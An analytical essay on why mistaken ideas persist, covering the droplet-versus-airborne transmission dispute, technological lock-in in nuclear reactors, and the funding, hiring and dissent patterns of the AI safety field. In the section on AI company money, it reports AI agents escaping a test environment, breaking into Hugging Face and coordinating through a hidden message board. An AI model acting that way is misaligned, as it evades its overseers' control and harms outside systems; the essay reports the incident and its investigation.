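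Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, traced the five-micrometre figure back through the citations in medical guidelines. Often there was no citation, and other documents led back to William Wells, an engineer who studied airborne infection in the 1930s. But Wells's 1934 papers don't mention five micrometres. Wells had put the boundary at about 100 micrometres, above which particles fall before they dry out and below which they dry out and float. A five-micrometre particle has 1/8,000 the volume of a 100-micrometre one and takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres in still air.

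The smaller figure came from research on a different question. In the 1930s and 1940s, scientists studying the air that workers breathe found that only particles of about one to five micrometres reach the deepest part of the lungs, where tuberculosis has to start its infection. In 1962 Wells's former colleagues published an experiment in which they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected, but none did in a second group that breathed the same air after it was treated with ultraviolet light.

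Tuberculosis was the first important natural disease that modern experts accepted as airborne. Randall and colleagues think people then confused the size of particles that reach the deep lung with the size of particles that stay in the air. In 1964 Alexander Langmuir, the chief epidemiologist at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used the five-micrometre boundary and justified it by where particles settle in the lungs. The explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, since they found no document that makes the connection explicitly.

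The wider belief that droplets mattered most was older. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. In 1910 Chapin was still fighting the ancient theory that bad air causes disease, and complained that people would not guard against infection by contact while they feared the air. He had little evidence against airborne infection, and proposed only discarding it "as a working hypothesis". His successors treated the proposal as established fact.

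They also assumed the droplet theory when interpreting new evidence. In one study of military barracks, Langmuir's group found that illness fell when soldiers had more space, and counted this as support for droplets. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so airborne transmission would have produced the same result. Most experts did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s. Jimenez and colleagues complain of a double standard, in which experts accepted that a disease was droplet-borne without much proof, but accepted that it was airborne only after researchers had ruled out every other route.

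### From a definition to a ward

Hospitals used different equipment for the two categories. Staff generally wore surgical masks against droplets, but might need tight-fitting respirators and special isolation rooms for airborne diseases.

An exhibit from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows how directly the definition affected the choice of protective equipment. It cites the World Health Organization (WHO) definition of droplets as larger than five micrometres, then requires respirators during medical procedures that may create aerosols. Yet the same passage states that particles of five to ten micrometres can stay in the air beyond two metres and may get past a face mask.

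The rule about keeping one or two metres apart had a similar history. Before 1900, German researchers had found bacteria on plates up to nine metres from people who sneezed. But 1940s photographs of sneezes covered an area only one or two metres wide, which Randall and colleagues think helped fix attention on that distance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, schools spent billions of dollars on plastic screens that could stop droplets but not floating particles.

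### The dispute in 2020

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. In July, 239 scientists signed a letter urging health agencies to recognise airborne transmission. The WHO conceded that month that airborne transmission was possible, and began to promote ventilation in November. It did not state clearly on its website until December 2021 that the virus spreads through the air at both short and long range. The CDC posted a similar statement in September 2020, removed it three days later, and accepted airborne transmission in May 2021.

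The people making these decisions had little expertise in the physics. According to Randall and colleagues, the WHO's infection-control committee included several specialists in handwashing but none in airborne disease. Barry Jones, who chairs a British campaign alliance, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a group of government advisers had given the correct boundary of 100 micrometres in April 2020 "and that was ignored".

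Jimenez and colleagues suggest several reasons why the droplet theory lasted. It gave simple advice and frightened people less than the idea of infected air. Asking people to wash their hands cost governments less than ventilating public buildings. Officials who had called the rival view misinformation also risked embarrassment. And the advice partly worked, because keeping one's distance reduces exposure to floating particles as well as to droplets. A wrong theory that gives fairly good advice can last a long time because its users see few obvious failures.

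Both histories come largely from scientists who argued for airborne transmission during the pandemic, so their account of their opponents' motives calls for some caution. The physics and the missing citations are easier to check. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, a review by Wang's team, suggests that COVID-19 and several other infections may spread mainly through the air. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the first British guidance was flawed because it was based on the assumption that the virus spread by contact.

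### The case for caution

Some infection-control specialists doubted that COVID-19 was airborne because they expected an airborne disease to be far more contagious. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, compared with two or three for the original strain of COVID-19. Jimenez and colleagues respond that tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19.

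Another reason was that physicists can show where particles go, but not how many people the particles infect or how many infections a respirator prevents. In 2022, Mark Loeb's team published a randomised trial comparing surgical masks with respirators among about 1,000 healthcare workers. In the mask group, 10.5 per cent caught COVID-19, compared with 9.3 per cent in the respirator group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from respirators, and infections caught outside work may have hidden such a benefit.

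Supply also mattered, because respirators were scarce in early 2020. If all staff had worn one for every patient, there might have been none left for the most dangerous procedures. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) also notes that the right precautions depend on how severe a disease is, who is immune and what a hospital can afford. For example, a patient with a common cold doesn't need an isolation room, even if the cold spreads through the air.

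These are good arguments against requiring respirators everywhere, but they don't justify telling the public that the virus was not airborne. Specialists may have found it hard to separate the two questions because the existing rules required expensive precautions for any virus classed as airborne.

The 2024 report weakened that connection. It describes "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes, without dividing them into large and small. People can inhale the particles at any distance, or the particles can land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. But the report stresses that inhalation at short range does not automatically require full airborne precautions, and WHO postponed changing its guidance until after further research.

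The consultation had begun in November 2021, and one draft received 523 comments. Six of the 23 people who wrote the Jimenez history took part, one as co-chair, so the WHO had included some of its critics. Some members still held what the report calls "diametrically opposed positions" on the science.

The inquiry's final report on healthcare, *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, recommends that those writing British guidance in the next pandemic allow for every plausible route of transmission until evidence rules it out, and explain the reasons for each precaution. Such an explanation might have exposed the five-micrometre error earlier, because a reader who knew the figure came from lung research could have asked what it had to do with how particles fall.

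### Increasing returns and early accidents

The droplet dispute involved pride and professional rivalry as well as the cost of change. Economists have studied the effects of that cost alone. Their models start from *increasing returns*, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to, whichever gauge that is.

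According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but economists could not say which firm that would be. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur treated this as a question of chance.

An urn holding one red ball and one blue ball, each standing for a technology, illustrates the idea. Every customer draws a ball at random, buys the technology of that colour, and returns the ball along with another of the same colour. If the first customer draws red, the second has a two-in-three chance of drawing red. If the second also draws red, the third has a three-in-four chance. If the first three all draw red, red has a 94 per cent chance of ending up with most of the market, even though the two technologies started out equal. Later draws matter much less. The first red draw raises red's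 share of the balls from 50 to 67 per cent, but when the urn holds 50 of each colour, another red draw adds only half a percentage point.

The losing colour never dies out in this urn, but it can if the feedback is stronger, for example if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With two red balls and one blue, the chance of red is then four in five. If the first draw is red, there is a 54 per cent chance that nobody will ever draw blue.

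Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that under increasing returns, accidents in customers' choices of technology need not cancel out over time, as they would if customers tossed a coin. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that the winning technology is not necessarily the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to dislodge it.

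### The light-water reactor

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applied this theory to nuclear energy. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons so the chain reaction continues. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas.

Cowan attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose a light-water design, which first powered the *Nautilus* at sea in 1955. His team then adapted a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier to build Shippingport, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania that opened in 1957. Compactness, vital in a submarine, matters much less on land, but by the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market, light water had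 a long lead.

Public money helped to create the market. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Around 40 per cent of the commission's share went to power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what companies would have to pay after an accident. The department estimates that this protection was worth at least as much, up to 2005, as the commission spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though it calls such estimates highly uncertain.

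Both subsidies were open to other designs, and the commission also paid for experiments with some of them, including reactors cooled by liquid sodium. But a general subsidy for building reactors mostly benefits the design that companies are ready to build. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, which extended the design's lead. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water in 1969. American regulators wrote their general design criteria for water-cooled plants, and in 2019 Congress had to order them to produce rules for other kinds.

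A design with a head start can beat a better one. Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100, the first plant of design B costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts a design's cost by 10 per cent. B is always cheaper when equal numbers of each have been built. But if the navy has already paid for eight A plants, the ninth costs about 72, and a power company would be foolish to pay 90 for the first B.

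### Was light water worse?

Cowan writes in the abstract that light water "is considered inferior" to other technologies. One engineering argument for that view is that some heavy-water reactors can refuel without shutting down. Another is that a gas-cooled reactor heats up more slowly if its cooling fails. But light-water reactors are compact and don't need expensive heavy water, so which technology is better depends on how one weighs these advantages.

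Experience hasn't settled whether light-water reactors are better than the alternatives. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and had severe trouble with some of them. Construction of Dungeness B began in the mid-1960s, but it supplied no electricity until 1983. Britain later chose a light-water design for Sizewell B. Canada did better with heavy water and exported its reactors to several countries, including South Korea, which nevertheless built mostly light-water plants. The Soviet Union, working separately from the Americans, also came to rely heavily on light water. That might mean the design is simply good, but the Soviet navy, like the American one, had used it in submarines.

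The rival reactors may have done badly because engineers had less practice with them, as a supporter of Cowan could argue. Their poor results are therefore equally consistent with inferior designs and with lock-in. A fair test would require building similar numbers of each design, which nobody has done. Cowan explains convincingly why light water got ahead, but nobody knows whether the world would have been better off with another reactor.

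The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have raised a further objection to such theories. They argue that adopting an inferior technology is a costly mistake only if people could have known at the time that it was inferior and switched for less than the switch was worth. In the invented example, an industry that changed to B would pay about 45 more for its first eight plants than if it had stayed with A, and would not recover that money until its 26th plant. If it expected to build only 20, staying with A, the worse design, would be the right decision.

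### Lock-in without bias

Each power company in that example could know that B is the better design, have no attachment to A, and still be right to buy A. Lock-in therefore differs from the trap Akerlof and Michaillat described, which disappears if judges stop favouring candidates who share their beliefs. It also differs from Zollman's model, in which unlucky results mislead open-minded researchers into giving up on a better treatment. Locked-in people may have no false beliefs, and a survey of their opinions would find no orthodoxy even though they all did the same thing.

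Fairer reviewers would therefore not help much. Someone would have to pay for the early B plants, or the buyers would have to switch together. Railways in the American South switched together in 1886, when they converted thousands of miles of track to a gauge compatible with the rest of the country in about two days. They could do this because they agreed on the goal and the work was mostly moving one rail a few inches. Changing course may also be easy where the tools are mainly software, as in AI interpretability research, where scientists who study the inner workings of AI models have revised some of their assumptions.

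In the droplet case, bias and lock-in are hard to separate. If cost had been the only obstacle, specialists should have readily accepted the physics once doing so no longer committed hospitals to buying respirators. Many agreed in 2024 to drop the size boundary, on terms that did not change the precautions, which suggests that cost had been a large part of the problem. But some experts still rejected parts of the science for reasons unrelated to the cost of respirators.

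## AI safety: who trains, funds and employs its researchers

If ideas in AI safety are slow to change, the likely reasons are how people enter the field, how few donors fund it, and how much of the work happens inside AI companies. Expensive equipment is a less likely reason, because researchers work mostly with software and own little that would cost as much to replace as a nuclear power station.

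*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, traces much of the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. People in the field therefore built their own training programmes and forums, and sought money from private donors. Transformer is itself tied to the field through its main funder, which is also the largest funder of AI safety.

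### How many people work on it

The newest count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), puts the field at about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 respectively for 2022.

Nobody seems to have counted the early members, but the growth rate allows a rough estimate. The author's fitted curve has technical staff increasing by about 21 per cent a year from 2010. Working backwards at that rate from the 620 people listed for 2025 gives about 36 in 2010, which is plausible because only three of the listed technical groups existed by then.

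The count has errors in both directions. It leaves out academics who work on safety but don't call it that, and readers thought it missed many organisations, including Chinese institutes. But it lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff may be partly due to better searching. About half of those people work at organisations founded before 2022, some of which the earlier estimate could have missed.

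If the totals are roughly right, almost two-thirds of the people in the field in 2025 had joined within the previous three years. A handful of recent training programmes may have shaped most of the AI safety workforce, whereas most members of an older discipline trained long ago under teachers with a variety of views.

### The ways in

The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and according to Transformer it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Many similar fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Even so, by one estimate from spring 2026, they would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the 2025 count for the whole field.

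Few of these programmes have formal entry requirements. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists routes for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, and most of the programmes say that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. AI safety has no equivalent of the medical degree that American psychoanalysts required for decades, and a career-changer with no contacts can apply to MATS.

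Getting a job afterwards is harder. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that they are extremely selective because a shortage of senior researchers makes them want recruits who need little supervision. That requirement tests skill, but for jobs in management and "field-building" (recruiting and training others), employers often also want people who are "mission-aligned". This is sensible, since someone who decides which students to recruit needs to understand what the field is for. However, it also screens out capable managers who doubt that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, and who might ask useful questions about how the field's money is spent.

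Personal contacts help too. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research group called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring an acquaintance is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. It saves a lot of work when hundreds of people apply for a few places, but it also favours people already in the same social circle. AI safety researchers are unusually concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of them live and work together.

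The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, explicitly requires applicants for membership to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by publishing a lot of good work on LessWrong, the larger and more open forum from which it grew. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. This resembles the "anointment" that Kirsner described among psychoanalysts, in that insiders judge quality by their own standards, but the consequences are much smaller. A psychoanalyst who was never made a training analyst could not train candidates, whereas a researcher without Forum membership can still post on LessWrong, publish at a conference and get a job.

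When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

### How ideas travel through the field

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed's team published an ethnographic study of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They argued that several overlapping groups had merged to form it, including effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and people who study threats to human survival. The team examined four settings where the community develops its ideas and passes them on.

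The first was online community-building, through forums and career advice. The researchers describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks. The second was forecasting. Predictions about when AI will match human abilities can make some research look urgent and other research too slow to be worthwhile. The third was research papers, many of which circulated on the community's own forums. The fourth was prize competitions, which can attract outsiders but let the organisers choose the question.

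Ahmed's team thought these activities reinforce one another, and that members carry the ideas with them into companies, universities and government. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's normative route, in which people with similar training take the same methods to whoever hires them.

An ethnography can show how such a process works, but not how strong it is. The student in the example may have adopted the community's beliefs in the reading group, or may have joined because they already held them. To separate the two, researchers would have to record applicants' opinions before they enter a programme, then follow both those who got in and those who narrowly missed a place. The study also had no comparison group. Climate scientists have career advice, forecasts and prizes too, so finding them in AI safety doesn't show that the field is unusually closed. Describing how a belief spread also doesn't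 show whether it is true.

### Where the money comes from

Much of this activity depends on a few donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026, as of 1 November. Manifund, a website where donors can support individual projects, is one of the 13. The figures are in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
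|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven others | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many of the routes into AI safety depend on it. For example, it gave BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026, BlueDot also took over Coefficient's programme of grants for people changing career.

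Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. A single funder would score 1, and four equal funders would score 0.25. The index for 2025 is about 0.54, which is the sum of the largest terms (0.72² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.05²) and the small funders' terms. The expected index for 2026 is about 0.33. The reciprocal of the index gives the equivalent number of equal funders, which is about 1.8 for 2025 and an expected three for 2026.

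This large change in one year comes from new money rather than cuts by Coefficient, whose own giving is set to more than double. But the figures for 2026 are uncertain. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects the organisation to give away $2 billion in total, about half of it to global health charities. If the $1 billion all went to AI safety, almost nothing would be left for its other causes, such as farm animal welfare. If $800 million went to AI safety instead, Coefficient's share would be about 48 per cent. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

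Some money also appears twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, as well as most government spending. Including these would make the field as a whole look less dependent on Coefficient, but they do little for a small charity that can't get a government contract and doesn't want a company's money.

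Counting organisations instead of donors makes the funding look more varied than it is. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, another fund on the list. Adding these sums to Coefficient's raises the 2026 index to about 0.35.

However, the same donor can get quite different results from different judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on 12 part-time recommenders in three groups. It expected its "Freedom" group to recommend $2–4 million, but that group recommended $31 million, more than either of the others. The fund's other donor, Jaan Tallinn, has priorities that an AI company might dislike, including liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

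### When the largest donor withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Good Ventures explained that it had expanded too quickly, and that each new topic took up its leaders' time and energy. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

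Five per cent of a very large donor's budget can be most of the funding for a small research topic. One affected area was research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it and publicly invited other donors to fund it. The staff also acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

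Good Ventures did not publish a list of the sub-causes, and people who depended on its money complained that they could not tell what it would no longer fund. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, also lost access to the money. Its head, Oliver Habryka, argued that the donors were excluding particular methods, associations and conclusions while claiming only to be concentrating on fewer priorities. He added that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him for years from developing other sources of funding.

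Moskovitz replied at length in public. He said that each grant took up his attention and political influence and caused him stress, and that these limited him more than money did. He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money. He had tried judging grants one at a time, but his first impressions had not predicted well which ones he would later regret. So he preferred a broad rule, even if it left some valuable work unfunded. He largely agreed with Habryka about alternative funders, and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had stood in the way. When Habryka described how the staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect, and said he had not intended it.

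It is hard to argue that donors must fund work they don't believe in, but problems arise when one donor is much larger than the rest. Among twenty donors of similar size, Moskovitz's limited attention would hardly matter. Here it helped decide which questions a whole field had the money to study, and it gave other grantees a reason to guess what might annoy him. In Francis's account of movement capture, the funder wanted to redirect the NAACP. Moskovitz wanted less responsibility for the people he funded, but the effect on what gets studied can be similar.

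In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its funding exclusions. It was again willing to consider, case by case, work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. The following year Moskovitz agreed to put money into Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had launched. These reversals suggest that the exclusions were not a fixed orthodoxy, though they may not have helped researchers who had already left a topic for lack of money.

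### One large funder or several

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued in 2026 that two organisations the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. He thinks concentration should be judged by whether anyone could replace a grantee's main funder if it withdrew, rather than by the number of funders. Nobody could replace Coefficient for many of its grantees. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?"

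He gives other reasons. A single programme officer's mistake can close an organisation that has nowhere else to apply. Scandal or bankruptcy at one funder can damage everyone, as happened in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund. One organisation is also unlikely to be good at assessing both a $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established one.

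Lewars also gives arguments against his view. New funders would compete for the few experienced grantmakers and would probably make worse decisions at first. A more serious objection is the "unilateralist's curse". If any one of several funders can back a project alone, a harmful project can go ahead when just one of them misjudges it. In AI safety, such a project might be research that accidentally helps someone build a dangerous system.

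If each funder independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project, the project's chance of getting money is 5 per cent with one funder, 23 per cent with five and 54 per cent with fifteen. Having more funders also helps valuable but unfashionable projects. If each funder has a 20 per cent chance of backing such a project, its chance of getting money rises from 20 per cent with one funder to 67 per cent with five. If the two kinds of project are equally common, moving from one funder to five is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a valuable one does good.

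How many independent funders the field should have depends on how bad the worst projects are. Someone who fears that a bad grant could speed up a catastrophe will want fewer of them, or some way for them to veto one another. Lewars wants a handful of large professional funders who consult one another, and points out that a lone funder has no equal who could talk it out of a mistake. Consultation would reduce the harm, but it may also lead funders to reject unfashionable projects.

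The calculation also assumes that the funders think independently. Only a few dozen people worldwide are AI safety grantmakers, and five funders that hire from that group may behave more like two. Lewars suggests recruiting from elsewhere, for instance from the many aid professionals who have recently lost their jobs. He acknowledges an interest in the outcome because he runs an advisory business and a small fund. The fund works on global health, however, and would not gain directly from a change in AI safety.

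### Money from the AI companies

Several new funders may soon appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares.

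In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out a tenth each year would provide $37 billion. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Berger uses a similar figure, about $40 billion. Most of the money will presumably go to other causes, but if AI safety received 5 per cent of Ransohoff's figure, it would get as much as the 13 funders together expect to give in 2026.

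Many of the organisations that would receive this money examine the companies it comes from. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, so its money came mainly from a fortune made at Facebook. If an investigator got most of its income from OpenAI's own foundation, readers would have more reason to doubt a favourable report.

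Employees of an AI company may sincerely believe that companies like theirs best serve safety by building the most advanced models carefully. They will tend to give more to groups whose work fits that belief, such as those that design tests for new models, and less to groups that want to halt development. Even if nobody gave an improper instruction, the first kind of group would grow faster over several years, as the moderate wing did in the earlier example of how funders select.

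This is still a prediction, but one critic has proposed ways to check it within five years. If the worry is right, money derived from Anthropic should supply more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety charities, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The second test is more informative, though such groups might also grow slowly because donors find their proposals unrealistic. The effect may be milder because Anthropic's employees disagree among themselves, some may fund its critics, and governments also pay for a growing amount of safety work.

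Some funders have taken precautions. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it invests in AI companies, it will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it supports.

The Next Web points out that if AI companies lost value, the budget for scrutinising AI would shrink too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the older donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, are also heavily invested in AI, so they might be unable to fill the gap. Someone replied to him that less money might be needed after such a crash, because AI would probably be advancing more slowly. That would be true of some research, but not of scrutiny of models already in use.

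### Working inside the companies

AI companies influence the field more directly as employers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 technical researchers, of whom 90, or about 15 per cent, work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. That share is probably too low, because the author had to estimate each team's size from outside the companies.

AI companies attract safety researchers with higher pay and access to advanced models. The average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Companies also control the most advanced models, and Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join one to study them. Some company employees, however, reported having little more access than academics do.

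Technical researchers have a freedom that Michels's party officials lacked, because their skills are in high demand. If they fall out with a charity or its donors, they can often find better-paid work at a company. They have fewer choices after falling out with the companies, which may make them careful about criticising companies in public.

Employees may also need permission to publish. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish in about 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee, who requested anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than scientific quality. The former employee said this influenced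 which projects people chose, since few wanted to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar for claims about AI's benefits was "much, much lower" than for claims about its drawbacks.

By contrast, Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, felt "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure when he worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, though he thought staying insulated had probably become harder since.

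These accounts come from very few people, all of whom have left the company, and they can't show how often review changes or stops a paper. Companies also have legitimate reasons to check what they release, including protecting trade secrets and withholding details that would help an attacker. But if the anonymous accounts are accurate, the published work contains too few worrying results, as in the earlier example of withheld studies, and outsiders may have no other source on the newest models.

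Outside investigators can correct some of this. After the Hugging Face break-in, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers were able to spend six days at OpenAI's premises because the company had invited them. Their joint report described how the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board.

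## AI safety: how it treats dissent and revises its assumptions

Many of AI safety's harshest critics work in the field and publish on its own forums, where readers often upvote their posts. This is some evidence that the field does not punish dissent. But writing a forum post is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job or grant, and colleagues can praise a criticism without changing what they do.

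### Easy problems and important ones

One such criticism concerns alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a programme such as MATS. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors that people use to check on it. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying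 him. Wentworth thinks Bob's work does nothing for humanity's chances of survival, but its effect on those chances is very hard to measure, while his results are easy to see.

Suppose 50 people start out like Alice and 50 like Bob, and after each grant 30 per cent of the Alices and 80 per cent of the Bobs continue. After two grants, four or five Alices and 32 Bobs remain, and most newcomers will learn from a Bob. Unlike the promotion model, this one doesn't assume that people prefer those who think like them.

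Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, in which a third researcher, Carol, wonders whether she could solve Alice's problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, turns back within seconds to something easier, and justifies the choice later. AI companies may also select among theories, since a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory seems to allow that.

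The post assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and links to arguments for that claim elsewhere. Its selection story works whether or not the claim is true, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. The post therefore explains how the field could have gone wrong but doesn't show that it did. When LessWrong users later reviewed it, one gave it minus 4 points, arguing that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of MATS scholars and that much of the supposed streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another gave it plus 4 and praised the account of flinching. The critical reviewer has a point, because a problem's importance doesn't justify paying a hundred people to work on it if none of them can make progress.

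If short grants drive people like Alice away, more of them should stay when they have three years of funding instead of six months, so offering longer grants would partly test this explanation. Bob's case will become easier to judge as AI systems improve. If debate still helps people supervise much stronger systems, he was working on an important problem.

Wentworth would prefer to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community. He cares about skill rather than credentials, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. But this would still be a stricter entry standard than most AI safety programmes now apply, and a separate community could develop its own orthodoxy.

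### How "alignment" came to include building chatbots

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, thinks the field went wrong through self-serving reasoning and a fear of criticising powerful people. In *What just happened?* (2026), he says the plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (the general power of AI systems), but alignment researchers instead did much of the work that made modern chatbots possible.

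The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers developed it as a first step towards supervising more advanced AI, but it also made a much better product. At OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times its size. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet, which some of its developers hoped would make models more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Researchers with safety motives also helped to start DeepMind's work on large language models, and Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

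Ngo blames two habits. Researchers justified projects by their expected consequences, which left a lot of room for wishful thinking. Some argued, for instance, that speeding up one ingredient of AI now would prevent a more sudden jump later, and each person could apply this argument to the ingredient they already wanted to work on. Their colleagues were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and gave company leaders the benefit of the doubt for years. Ngo admits to once voting down a post that criticised the field's silence about AI companies, apparently for fear of alienating OpenAI.

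That admission is good evidence because it embarrasses the person who made it, though it concerns only one vote. Others added recollections in the comments, including someone from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team who remembered telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously wrong. If that was typical, researchers did disagree, but outsiders who relied on their public statements could not have known.

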